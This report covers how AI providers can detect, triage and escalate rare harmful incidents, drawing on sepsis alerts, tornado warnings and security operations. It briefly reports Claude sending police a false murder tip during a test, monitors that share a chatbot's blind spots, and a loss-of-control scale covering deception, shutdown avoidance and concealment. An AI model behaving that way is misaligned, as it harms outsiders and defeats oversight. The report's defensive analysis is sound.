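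Epic disputed the study, partly because it used a low alert threshold. The company suggested a higher threshold for attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That would have reduced the false alerts, but the model would have missed more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis.

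The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians intervened. The University of Michigan quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, as objecting that this trained the model to predict the cases clinicians recognised, even though clinicians miss some. An AI company that trains a classifier on its reviewers' past decisions risks the same problem.

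Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four American health systems. With thresholds set to give 60% sensitivity, its precision ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. Half of the correct alerts came at least 1.9 hours before sepsis at one health system, and at least 10.3 hours before it at another.

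This is an improvement, but the 60% leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available. These patients were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, sensitivity there was about 42%.

Staff also receive alerts one at a time. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, precision was 2% to 4%. With a 12-hour limit, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. With no limit except the end of the stay, precision was 13% to 26%. An AI company that reports the precision of its alerts should therefore say how soon harm had to follow an alert for it to count as correct.

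### What improves precision most?

The table below applies different changes to the detector in the chatbot example, one at a time.

| Change | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Raise sensitivity to 100% | 100 | 100,000 | 0.10% |
| Cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Check only the riskiest 1% of conversations | 76 | 1,000 | 7% |
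| Alert only on accounts with two flags in a day | 25 accounts | 200 accounts | 11% |

Lowering the false-positive rate is the most dependable way to reduce the share of alerts that are false. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example where 1% of interactions are attacks and a defence stops 90% of them. If the defence also interrupts 1% of harmless interactions, 47.6% of the interactions it stops are attacks. If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must also fall tenfold to keep that share about the same.

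Raising the alert threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but for some monitors only up to a point. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that many harmless cases may receive the highest possible score. If a model rates conversations from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 0.5% of the harmless ones, no threshold can reduce the false-positive rate below 0.5% without turning off alerts entirely.

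Checking a smaller, riskier population can reduce the share of false alerts more, because it raises the base rate. The table assumes that the riskiest 1% of conversations contain 80 of the 100 dangerous ones, and that the detector works as well on them as on the rest. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers.

The second assumption can fail in sepsis prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet precision was lower among the older patients (13.7% against 22.9%). The model wrongly flagged 32% of older patients without sepsis, compared with under 1% of younger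 ones, presumably because many older patients have other illnesses that resemble sepsis.

Something similar could easily happen with a chatbot. Conversations about explosives probably include more dangerous requests than conversations about gardening, but they also include more chemistry students and thriller writers whose harmless questions a classifier flags. A provider should measure the false-positive rate again in any group it singles out.

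Grouping evidence by account gives the best result in the table, but it relies on the strongest assumptions. The calculation assumes that 20 million accounts have five conversations each and that the 100 dangerous conversations come from 25 accounts with four each. If false flags were random, only about 200 harmless accounts would get two in one day. But false flags are unlikely to be random, because a novelist who triggers one will probably trigger another. If 20,000 such writers each had two flagged conversations in a day, precision would fall to about 0.1%. The rule would also miss anyone who had only one dangerous conversation.

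Alerting on any flag in an account's history would be even worse. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, someone who has five harmless conversations a day has an 84% chance of at least one flag within a year if errors are independent. False flags also accumulate over AI agents' long tasks. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector set to flag 5% of harmless individual actions flagged at least one action in 59% of tasks. Independent errors would have produced 69%, so the flags clustered, as they probably would for the novelist.

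*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes another option for computer networks, which is to wait for more evidence before acting. This suits slow misuse such as fraud better than an imminent attack. Hospitals sometimes mute further alerts about a patient for several hours, which looks similar but is riskier. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting reduced how well the model distinguished patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, probably because early false alarms had silenced later, correct ones. A provider that stops alerts about an account after one false alarm could make the same mistake.

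Axelsson was therefore right that better sensitivity improves precision only slightly. But his calculation fixed the size of an event at ten records, so it couldn't show how much a system might gain by examining a longer history. He listed the choice of unit as an open problem.

### How many people is 0.15%?

Some serious signals are much more common than one in a million. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. An estimated 0.07%, including some of the same users, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer put the totals at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates.

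At a base rate of 0.15%, a detector that flagged users with the same error rates as in the chatbot example would have a precision of about 59%. The number of cases is a bigger problem here than false alarms. Spending five minutes on each of 1.2 million people would take 100,000 hours a week, so most of them have to get help from the chatbot's own reply.

OpenAI's percentages count people who may be in distress, not AI incidents in which ChatGPT made things worse, for example by encouraging someone's suicide plan. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

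The estimates are also fragile, because at such low rates a small error in the false-positive rate changes the result a lot. Suppose 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It will flag 0.163% of users, more than twice the true share. A company that knows both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

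But if the company believes the false-positive rate is 0.12% when it is actually 0.1%, the formula gives 0.048%. Among 800 million users, that 0.02-percentage-point error would leave about 180,000 people out of the estimate.

OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and acknowledges that small differences in measurement can have a large effect, but it published no margin of error. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among about 0.07% of users, so reporting only the share of messages would make the same problem look much smaller.

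### How likely must an incident be before someone acts?

A precision of 8%, or even 0.1%, may be good enough if a missed incident is terrible and a false alarm costs little. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *L* the loss from ignoring a real incident. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and ignoring the alert has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

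*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Only 0.095% of the original detector's alerts are real, which is just below the threshold, so reading all of them would cost slightly more than it saved. The alerts that remain after the second check are nearly 80 times as likely to be real as the threshold requires.

The rule applies to each alert separately, so the highest-scoring of the original 100,000 could still be worth reading. The rule also assumes that a reviewer's intervention prevents the whole loss. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

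*C* and *L* are hard to agree on. A company may count a false alarm as five minutes of a reviewer's time, but the user might count it as a stranger reading a private conversation about their marriage. If the company suspends an account by mistake, a small business could lose a day's work. Each false alarm can also do more harm as the number of alerts grows, because tired reviewers may start to miss real ones. People who accept that a death is worse than an interruption may still disagree about whether it is a thousand or a million times worse, and that difference changes the threshold by a factor of a thousand.

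People harmed by missed incidents usually want a lower threshold. OpenAI said its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content that it should have blocked, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had discussed suicide or self-harm on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent had received an alert. A lower threshold might fix this, but it would also worry more parents with false alerts when their children were writing stories or researching homework.

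*ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents that carry out authorised hacking, leaves part of this choice to the user. A miss lets the agent attack something outside its permitted targets, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate command to a person for approval. The paper therefore recommends two settings, one that catches most violations with few false alarms and another that catches as many as possible before precision drops sharply.

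A cheap response justifies a lower threshold because it reduces *C*. In the invented figures below, a missed incident costs 1,000 units.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Show the user a crisis helpline | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Ask a person to read the conversation | 1 | 0.1% |
| Suspend the account | 100 | 9% |

About 8% of the alerts that pass both checks are correct, which is enough to justify human review but not automatic suspension. The table assumes that each response would prevent the same amount of harm, which overstates the benefit of showing a helpline number. If showing the helpline number prevented only a tenth as much harm, the precision needed to justify it would be about 0.1%, the same as for human review.

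*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) measured this trade-off in a narrower setting, where a monitor warns a language model that a step in its reasoning may be wrong. A correct warning can help the model fix its answer, but a false one can disrupt sound reasoning. In one case, accuracy could still improve overall when more than 70% of the warnings were false. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose reasoning was often disrupted by false warnings, at least 56% to 59% of the warnings had to be correct.

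Few providers can measure precisely how much worse a missed incident is than a false alarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* observes that, in practice, the number of alerts reviewers can handle usually determines the threshold. A provider can still use the formula to check whether it has enough reviewers. If it considers a missed incident 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but its staff only have time for alerts that are at least 5% likely to be real, then many alerts it considers worth reading are going unread.

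## What do false alarms and too many alerts do to people?

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it pays attention, and false alarms can reduce that attention in two ways. Members of the public may trust warnings less after some prove false, which is called the cry-wolf effect. For example, if ChatGPT wrongly warns a parent that their child is at risk, the parent may ignore the next message. Professionals who check alerts all day may examine each one less carefully because there are so many, which is called alert fatigue. A reviewer reading the 300th flagged conversation of a shift is more at risk of alert fatigue.

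### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote the first book on the effect, *Cry Wolf* (1984). His experiments began with a simple threat, then varied factors such as how closely warnings followed each other, how likely the threat was, and whether people could protect themselves. He also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restored the warning's credibility.

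*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) measured how false alarms affect decisions. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. In the experiment, 388 students each played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast, and most also saw a computer's advice on whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

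Different groups received advice with different thresholds. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
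| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares people's choices with those of a group that got no advice, so a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference. Trust rose as false alarms fell, but by less than half a point on a six-point scale. Compliance also rose until the 40% threshold, where the advice got its highest trust rating but made no difference to people's choices. LeClerc suggests that missed freezes had begun to make people less willing to follow the advice. Users may therefore tell a company that they trust its warnings even when they ignore them.

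In the experiment, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced false alarms slightly but had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But the experiment tested only a narrow range of accuracy. Even its worst advice was right about a third of the time, a much higher rate than most detectors of rare AI misuse can achieve.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Researchers have compared places to test whether false alarms make people complacent, and they disagree.

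Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the actual share of warnings in each area that were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. The study inferred a change in behaviour from the casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter.

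For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. For every ten percentage points higher a county's actual false-alarm ratio was, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

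People's beliefs about false alarms made no significant difference. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. People also disagreed about what the term meant. About 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

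In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. They ran four online surveys in 2016 with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The share of warnings that were false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they reported acting on a warning. Unexpectedly, people who thought this share was ten percentage points higher had about 8% higher odds of reporting that they had acted. Respondents put the share at 39% on average, when it was about 87% in their counties, and their estimates did not correlate with the local figure.

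Separating actual from perceived false alarms resolves part of the conflict, because the two are almost unrelated. The odd result for perceived false alarms may arise because sheltering makes false alarms seem common, rather than the other way round. Someone who goes to the basement at every warning has more reason to remember the times when nothing happened than someone who does not shelter.

The disagreement about actual false alarms is harder to resolve, and sample size alone doesn't explain it. A rough calculation from Lim and colleagues' figures suggests that their results are compatible with a fall in the odds of at most about 6% for each ten points, well short of the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found. The storms may partly explain the difference. Trainor and colleagues had at most 17 different county ratios, and their events ranged from violent tornadoes to warnings with no tornado.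 Their model did not include storm strength, so some people may have done nothing because there was little to shelter from. They urge caution about the result.

The southeastern surveys have a different weakness. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, and most of the others lived where nearly all had been. People may not notice the difference between false alarm rates of 85% and 95%. The surveys also relied on people's memory of a past warning, while Trainor and colleagues called soon after the event. Phones began delivering emergency alerts between the two studies, which may have changed how people checked and responded to warnings.

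Frequent false alarms therefore probably cause some deaths, but nobody can say with confidence how many. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter warning times had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by raising its warning threshold to reduce false alarms, or by lowering it to improve detection.

Public tolerance for false tornado warnings may not extend to false alarms about AI. Sheltering takes a few minutes, and Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when no tornado came. A parent may feel relieved to learn that an alert about their teenager was mistaken, but the teenager may feel spied on. A shop that loses its account for a day because of a false alarm has no similar reason to feel relieved. The tornado findings apply best to precautionary messages that ask little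 of the recipient, such as a notice telling business customers to check the output of a faulty update.

### Overridden alerts in clinics and hospitals

Software in many clinics warns doctors about harmful drug interactions and patients' drug allergies. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research showing that doctors override between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

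A high override rate doesn't by itself prove fatigue. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are useful. A doctor who dismisses only the 90 useless alerts has an override rate of 90%, and so does a doctor who dismisses 90 at random, but the second will miss about nine of the ten useful ones. To tell the two doctors apart, someone has to judge whether each alert deserved a response. This is slow, and Ancker and colleagues could not do it for the more than one million alerts they had.

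One study looked for the conditions under which clinicians accepted fewer alerts. Its records covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. The typical clinician also received nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted fewer than 1% of them.

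The researchers tested two explanations, overload and desensitisation. If clinicians were overloaded, those with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. If they were becoming desensitised, their acceptance of a new reminder should start high and decline as they got used to it.

The number of patients or visits did not affect how often clinicians accepted reminders. But for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for each five-percentage-point rise in the share that were repeats, meaning the same reminder had already appeared for the same patient that year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, but that test included only 46 clinicians. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to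 an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Whether clinicians become desensitised may therefore depend on the alert.

These are associations, and ignoring reminders could partly cause the repeats and longer lists. A reminder that a doctor ignores in October may well reappear in November, so doctors who accept few reminders would see more repeats and a longer list at each visit, even if neither had tired them. Only an experiment that removed repeats for some doctors and left them for others could settle this.

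*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Trained nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

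A patient brushing their teeth can set off an alarm that sounds until someone silences it. Even correct alarms often required no action from staff. Of 168 real episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were too short to need treatment.

Drew and colleagues studied the alarms rather than the nurses, so their figures measure the alarm burden but not its effect on care. They do describe a patient who died at another hospital after repeated alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on the unit recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

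*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on portable monitors, includes 48 studies that examined alerts. Of these, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and 4 a mixture. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off because they had found them exhausting.

Asking staff how tired they are of alerts can give misleading answers. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some people reported less fatigue from alerts that weren't very useful, because they had stopped relying on them. Similarly, a review team that reports little fatigue may be ignoring its alerts.

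### Security analysts and accurate alerts that don't matter

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's network for attacks, are probably the closest equivalent to an AI company's review team. Iyer, Wang and their co-authors collected 115 million alerts from one centre between 2018 and 2022, or nearly 80,000 a day. The centre recorded 11 successful attacks in that period. These figures show how much an analyst may have to read between serious events, but they don't measure precision, because one attack can cause many alerts and an alert about a failed attack is not false.

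*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey of 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviews with 21 people from seven centres. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent said one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

The interviews showed that many of these "false positives" were what analysts called benign triggers. The software had correctly detected what it was looking for, but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a folding piece of furniture that staff called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alert for a common type of attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because a real attack would look the same.

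Knowing what the customer sells would help here, whereas a better detector of those words would not. The same applies to a novelist whose murder scenes trigger a chatbot's violence classifier. Knowing what colleagues are doing also helps. One team investigated a flood of strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

Incentives can also increase the number of alerts. Outside firms that monitor a customer's network may pass on anything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent if they miss something. The customer's staff then have to sort through it. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of card data from Target, an American retailer. New software detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore alerted headquarters in Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically,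 but Target's security staff had disabled that feature.

### Is it volume, repetition or low precision?

Low precision probably does the most damage, since it gives people a good reason to stop looking. In laboratory work that LeClerc reviews, people responded more slowly to alarms that were right less often. Some participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was real, so if 10% of alarms were real, they responded to about 10% of them. When the alarms all look alike, someone who does this will miss about nine in ten of the real ones.

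The number of alerts matters too, but the evidence is less consistent. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. But Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Adding alerts must eventually do harm, because people have limited time in a shift, but they may cope better with a hundred useful alerts than with thirty useless ones.

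Repetition is partly a form of low precision, because a second alert about a patient whose doctor has already decided to continue a drug contains nothing new. Repetition is also the easiest of the three to fix. In the New York clinics, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

No study described here varied all three separately, so this ranking is a judgement. The ranking matters in practice because a company could solve a problem of volume alone by hiring more reviewers, but if low precision is the main problem, each new reviewer will learn to ignore the alerts as the others did.

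### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Stating the probability that an alert is real has the best support, because LeClerc and Joslyn tested it in an experiment. Some participants saw the chance of freezing alongside the computer's advice. With the 20% threshold, this reduced the average expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 a night to $991. Perfect decisions would have cost $920, so showing the probability removed about 45% of the avoidable cost. Compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust also rose, but that increase could have been due to chance.

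The chances in that experiment ranged from 8% to 51%, but an AI alert may be worth reading at 0.1%. In earlier work, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was only about 17% to 23%, people shown the probability salted less often than people shown only a temperature, even though salting was the better choice. A reviewer who sees "0.3%" on an alert may likewise skip it. Showing the company's 0.1% threshold beside it might prevent this, because the reviewer would see that 0.3% is three times the level that justifies a look. The alert could instead say that the account is 50 times as likely as average to be dangerous, but LeClerc notes that relative figures can make people too cautious.

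Grouping duplicate alerts makes sense, but it has had little direct testing. Ancker and colleagues call it a promising target but did not try it. An AI company could sensibly combine all the alerts about one account into a single case and move that case back up the queue when new evidence arrives. Muting all later alerts about an account after the first is riskier, as the sepsis data from hospitals near Boston showed.

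Severity tiers, which reserve the loudest alerts for the greatest dangers, are common in hospitals. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that they have proved feasible at single sites, as have systems that make doctors give a reason for overriding a serious alert. But a feasible system can still produce too many alarms. The monitors that Drew and colleagues studied had four tiers, from three continual beeps down to a silent message, and nurses still heard 187 alarms per bed each day. The hospital had moved several alarms to a louder tier than the manufacturer recommended.

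The bottom tier also needs attention. On those monitors, a silent message warned of a poor signal, and if nobody corrected the problem, the monitor could suspend all detection of abnormal rhythms. Tiers should also reflect accuracy. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that the accuracy of the six rhythm alarms ranged from 3.3% to 68.7%, so two alarms with the same sound could deserve very different levels of trust.

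Security analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues complained about "black-box" alarms that didn't explain what had triggered them, and about alarms that lacked context about the network or the business. This is evidence that analysts want explanations, but not that explanations improve their work. The kind of explanation also matters. LeClerc found that it made no difference to participants to be told how the computer worked out its advice and that following it would benefit them in the long run. A reviewer may get more from seeing the sentences that triggered a classifier than from reading a description of the classifier.

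Telling people how past alerts turned out can lead them to stop following good advice. LeClerc's participants learned each night whether it had frozen. In an early version of the game, the computer gave the best possible advice for the costs involved, and 25 of its 42 recommendations to salt were false alarms. On average, people followed the advice for three nights and then stopped. They could see each $1,000 wasted on a false alarm, but the savings appeared only over many nights. A company that tells reviewers about every false alarm should also tell them what the real alerts prevented and how many false alarms it expects for each real one.

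Trainor and colleagues note that the National Weather Service has no way of telling people that a warning was a false alarm, or why. If it did, the southeastern residents who guessed a false alarm rate of 39% would learn that the true rate was more than twice as high. Telling people about false alarms may still be better over time, but it wouldn't necessarily increase trust right away.

For reviewers, feedback is also a way to improve the alerts. One security firm in the interviews regularly went through old alerts with its customers to find out which ones they had wanted. The firm could then adjust its rules, which improves precision more than asking analysts to concentrate harder.

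### Letting language models do the triage

A language model can read its ten-thousandth alert as carefully as its first, so it is an obvious remedy for alert fatigue. Anthropic used Claude this way to search its own transcripts, and researchers did the same to look for scheming on X.

An exhausted reviewer misses alerts more or less at random, so a colleague may catch the next one from the same account, but a model that misclassifies a type of fraud may dismiss every case of it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* suggests that a triage model with the same blind spots as the chatbot will also tend to dismiss conversations in which the chatbot did harm without detecting it, and these may be the most important cases.

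Software that learns from people's responses to alerts can also learn the mistakes they make when tired. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes software that learns how each doctor responds to alerts and suppresses some accordingly. If a doctor dismisses useful warnings at the end of long shifts, such software could learn to hide them. An AI company that trains a triage model on its reviewers' closed cases runs the same risk, and reviewers would never see the hidden alerts, so they couldn't correct the model. Training on thoroughly investigated cases would be safer, even if there are far fewer of them.

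People therefore need to check the alerts the model dismisses as well as those it passes on. In the scheming study, for example, experts did not check the millions of posts that the first model threw out. Checking dismissed alerts is hard when incidents are rare. If a triage model did as well as the second check in the earlier chatbot example, it would dismiss about 99,000 false alerts a day along with nine or ten real ones, so about one in 10,000 dismissed alerts would be real. A person who read 300 randomly chosen dismissed alerts a day would find a real one about once every five weeks.

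A random sample of that size could reveal a disastrous triage model but not a moderately bad one. Reviewers would learn more by also reading the alerts that the model dismissed but nearly sent to them, and those that a different model would not have dismissed. They could also check dismissed alerts separately for each language and type of misuse, since wrongly dismissed alerts are likely to be concentrated in a few of them.

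The people who check the model can become complacent too. If nine in ten of the alerts it passes on are real, a busy reviewer may start approving them all, and the company would then suspend innocent users' accounts. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed security staff and found them wary of full automation. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that detection and first analysis needed a person. But only two reported using tools based on machine learning, so the survey provides little evidence of how people behave once a capable model does most of the reading.

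### Do these findings apply to AI safety reviewers?

The people in these studies were students, householders, clinicians and security analysts, and none reviewed conversations for an AI company. The Pulitzer Center's account of an OpenAI team that could not keep up suggests volume is a problem there, but a journalist's account can't establish how reviewers' accuracy changes as alerts accumulate.

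The findings about security analysts are the most likely to carry over to people who review AI alerts. Both groups look for rare, deliberate misuse in records of ordinary activity, and both see many alerts that are accurate but harmless. AI reviewers may have the harder task because they usually can't ask a user whether they are writing a novel, whereas an analyst can ask the networking team about a strange burst of traffic. Reviewers also read about suicide, abuse and violence, which could wear them down even without false alarms.

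Ancker and colleagues' results on repeated alerts plausibly apply here too, because a user who triggers a classifier once will often do so again. Their finding that workload made no difference is less transferable. They measured workload by how many patients clinicians saw in a year, which is weak evidence about how a reviewer performs in the sixth hour of a day when alerts have doubled.

AI companies could study this with records they probably already keep. If software assigns alerts to reviewers in random order, alerts opened in the last hour of a shift should be as likely to be real as those opened in the first. If reviewers escalate a smaller share as the shift goes on, that would be a sign of fatigue. The company could confirm it by having a rested colleague reread some of the late alerts.

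## Who should be told about a credible alert, and how soon?

A reviewer who confirms that an alert is credible may be able to close an account, but usually can't withdraw an update, write to every customer or call the police on the company's behalf. Someone with the authority to do these things has to hear about the alert in time to act, with enough evidence to make a decision.

### From reviewer to police

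Who should be told depends on whether the alert concerns a faulty product or a dangerous user. If a chatbot starts giving wrong drug doses after an update, the engineers who can reverse the update should be told first, and then the patients who may have relied on its answers. If a user seems to be planning a murder, the alert should go to people trained to judge threats, and perhaps to the police.

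The table gives one workable escalation ladder for both kinds of case. The last row is based on OpenAI's published process, while the other rows are suggestions, not an established standard.

| Who is told | Evidence needed | Who decides to tell them | Reversible action that can come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A score or report above the alert threshold | Software | Answer more cautiously, or end the chat |
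| Product owner (the manager responsible for the product) | Several confirmed cases, or one severe case | Reviewer | Switch off a feature or roll back an update |
| Executive | Signs that the harm is serious or spreading | Product owner, or the reviewer if the owner doesn't respond | Suspend the product |
| Affected users | Reason to think they can still protect themselves | Product owner, or an executive if the notice is public | Send a provisional notice that says what is still unknown |
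| Regulator | An event that meets the legal definition, or probably does | Executive, with legal advice | Send a short first notice and correct it later |
| Police | A credible and imminent risk to somebody | Trained investigators, with outside experts for hard cases | Pause the account and preserve its records |

Staff don't have to follow these escalation steps in order. A threat to kill someone tonight should reach the police within hours, and the product owner can hear about it the next morning. A reviewer also needs a way to bypass a product owner who doesn't answer, because the owner would have to withdraw the product and so has a reason to wait for more evidence.

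Reversible actions let a company limit harm before it knows exactly what has happened. The less harm a mistaken action would do, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it. When OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it could have reinstated the update if the complaints had turned out to be mistaken. A company can't reverse a call to the police in the same way, because it can't control what they do next.

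OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software first flags accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. The few cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk.

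Telling parents is a possible step between keeping an alert inside the company and contacting the police. OpenAI may notify a parent whose account is linked to their teenager's if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parent receives only the information needed to keep the child safe, not the conversation. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted these parents when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

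On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further steps that give reviewers more choices than ignoring an account or banning it. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will answer more conservatively when a user's recent chats show warning signs, which OpenAI did not define.

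An incident can affect people who are not users. Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip during an Anthropic test they were not part of, and the company told them about it 81 days later. A company's customer list won't identify such people, so the logs have to record which outside systems an AI agent has interacted with.

### Five warning levels

A company can also decide in advance how much evidence should trigger each response. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a scale for this, adapted from how intelligence agencies watch for an approaching attack. The institute defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system goes outside its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results.

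The scale has five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments or uses |
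| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and harm on a large scale |

The indicators are seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, and acquiring resources without permission. The institute uses "indicator" for a behaviour that would be a warning sign and "indication" for documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. This distinction is useful because a company can agree on what would worry it before anyone has a reason to explain the evidence away.

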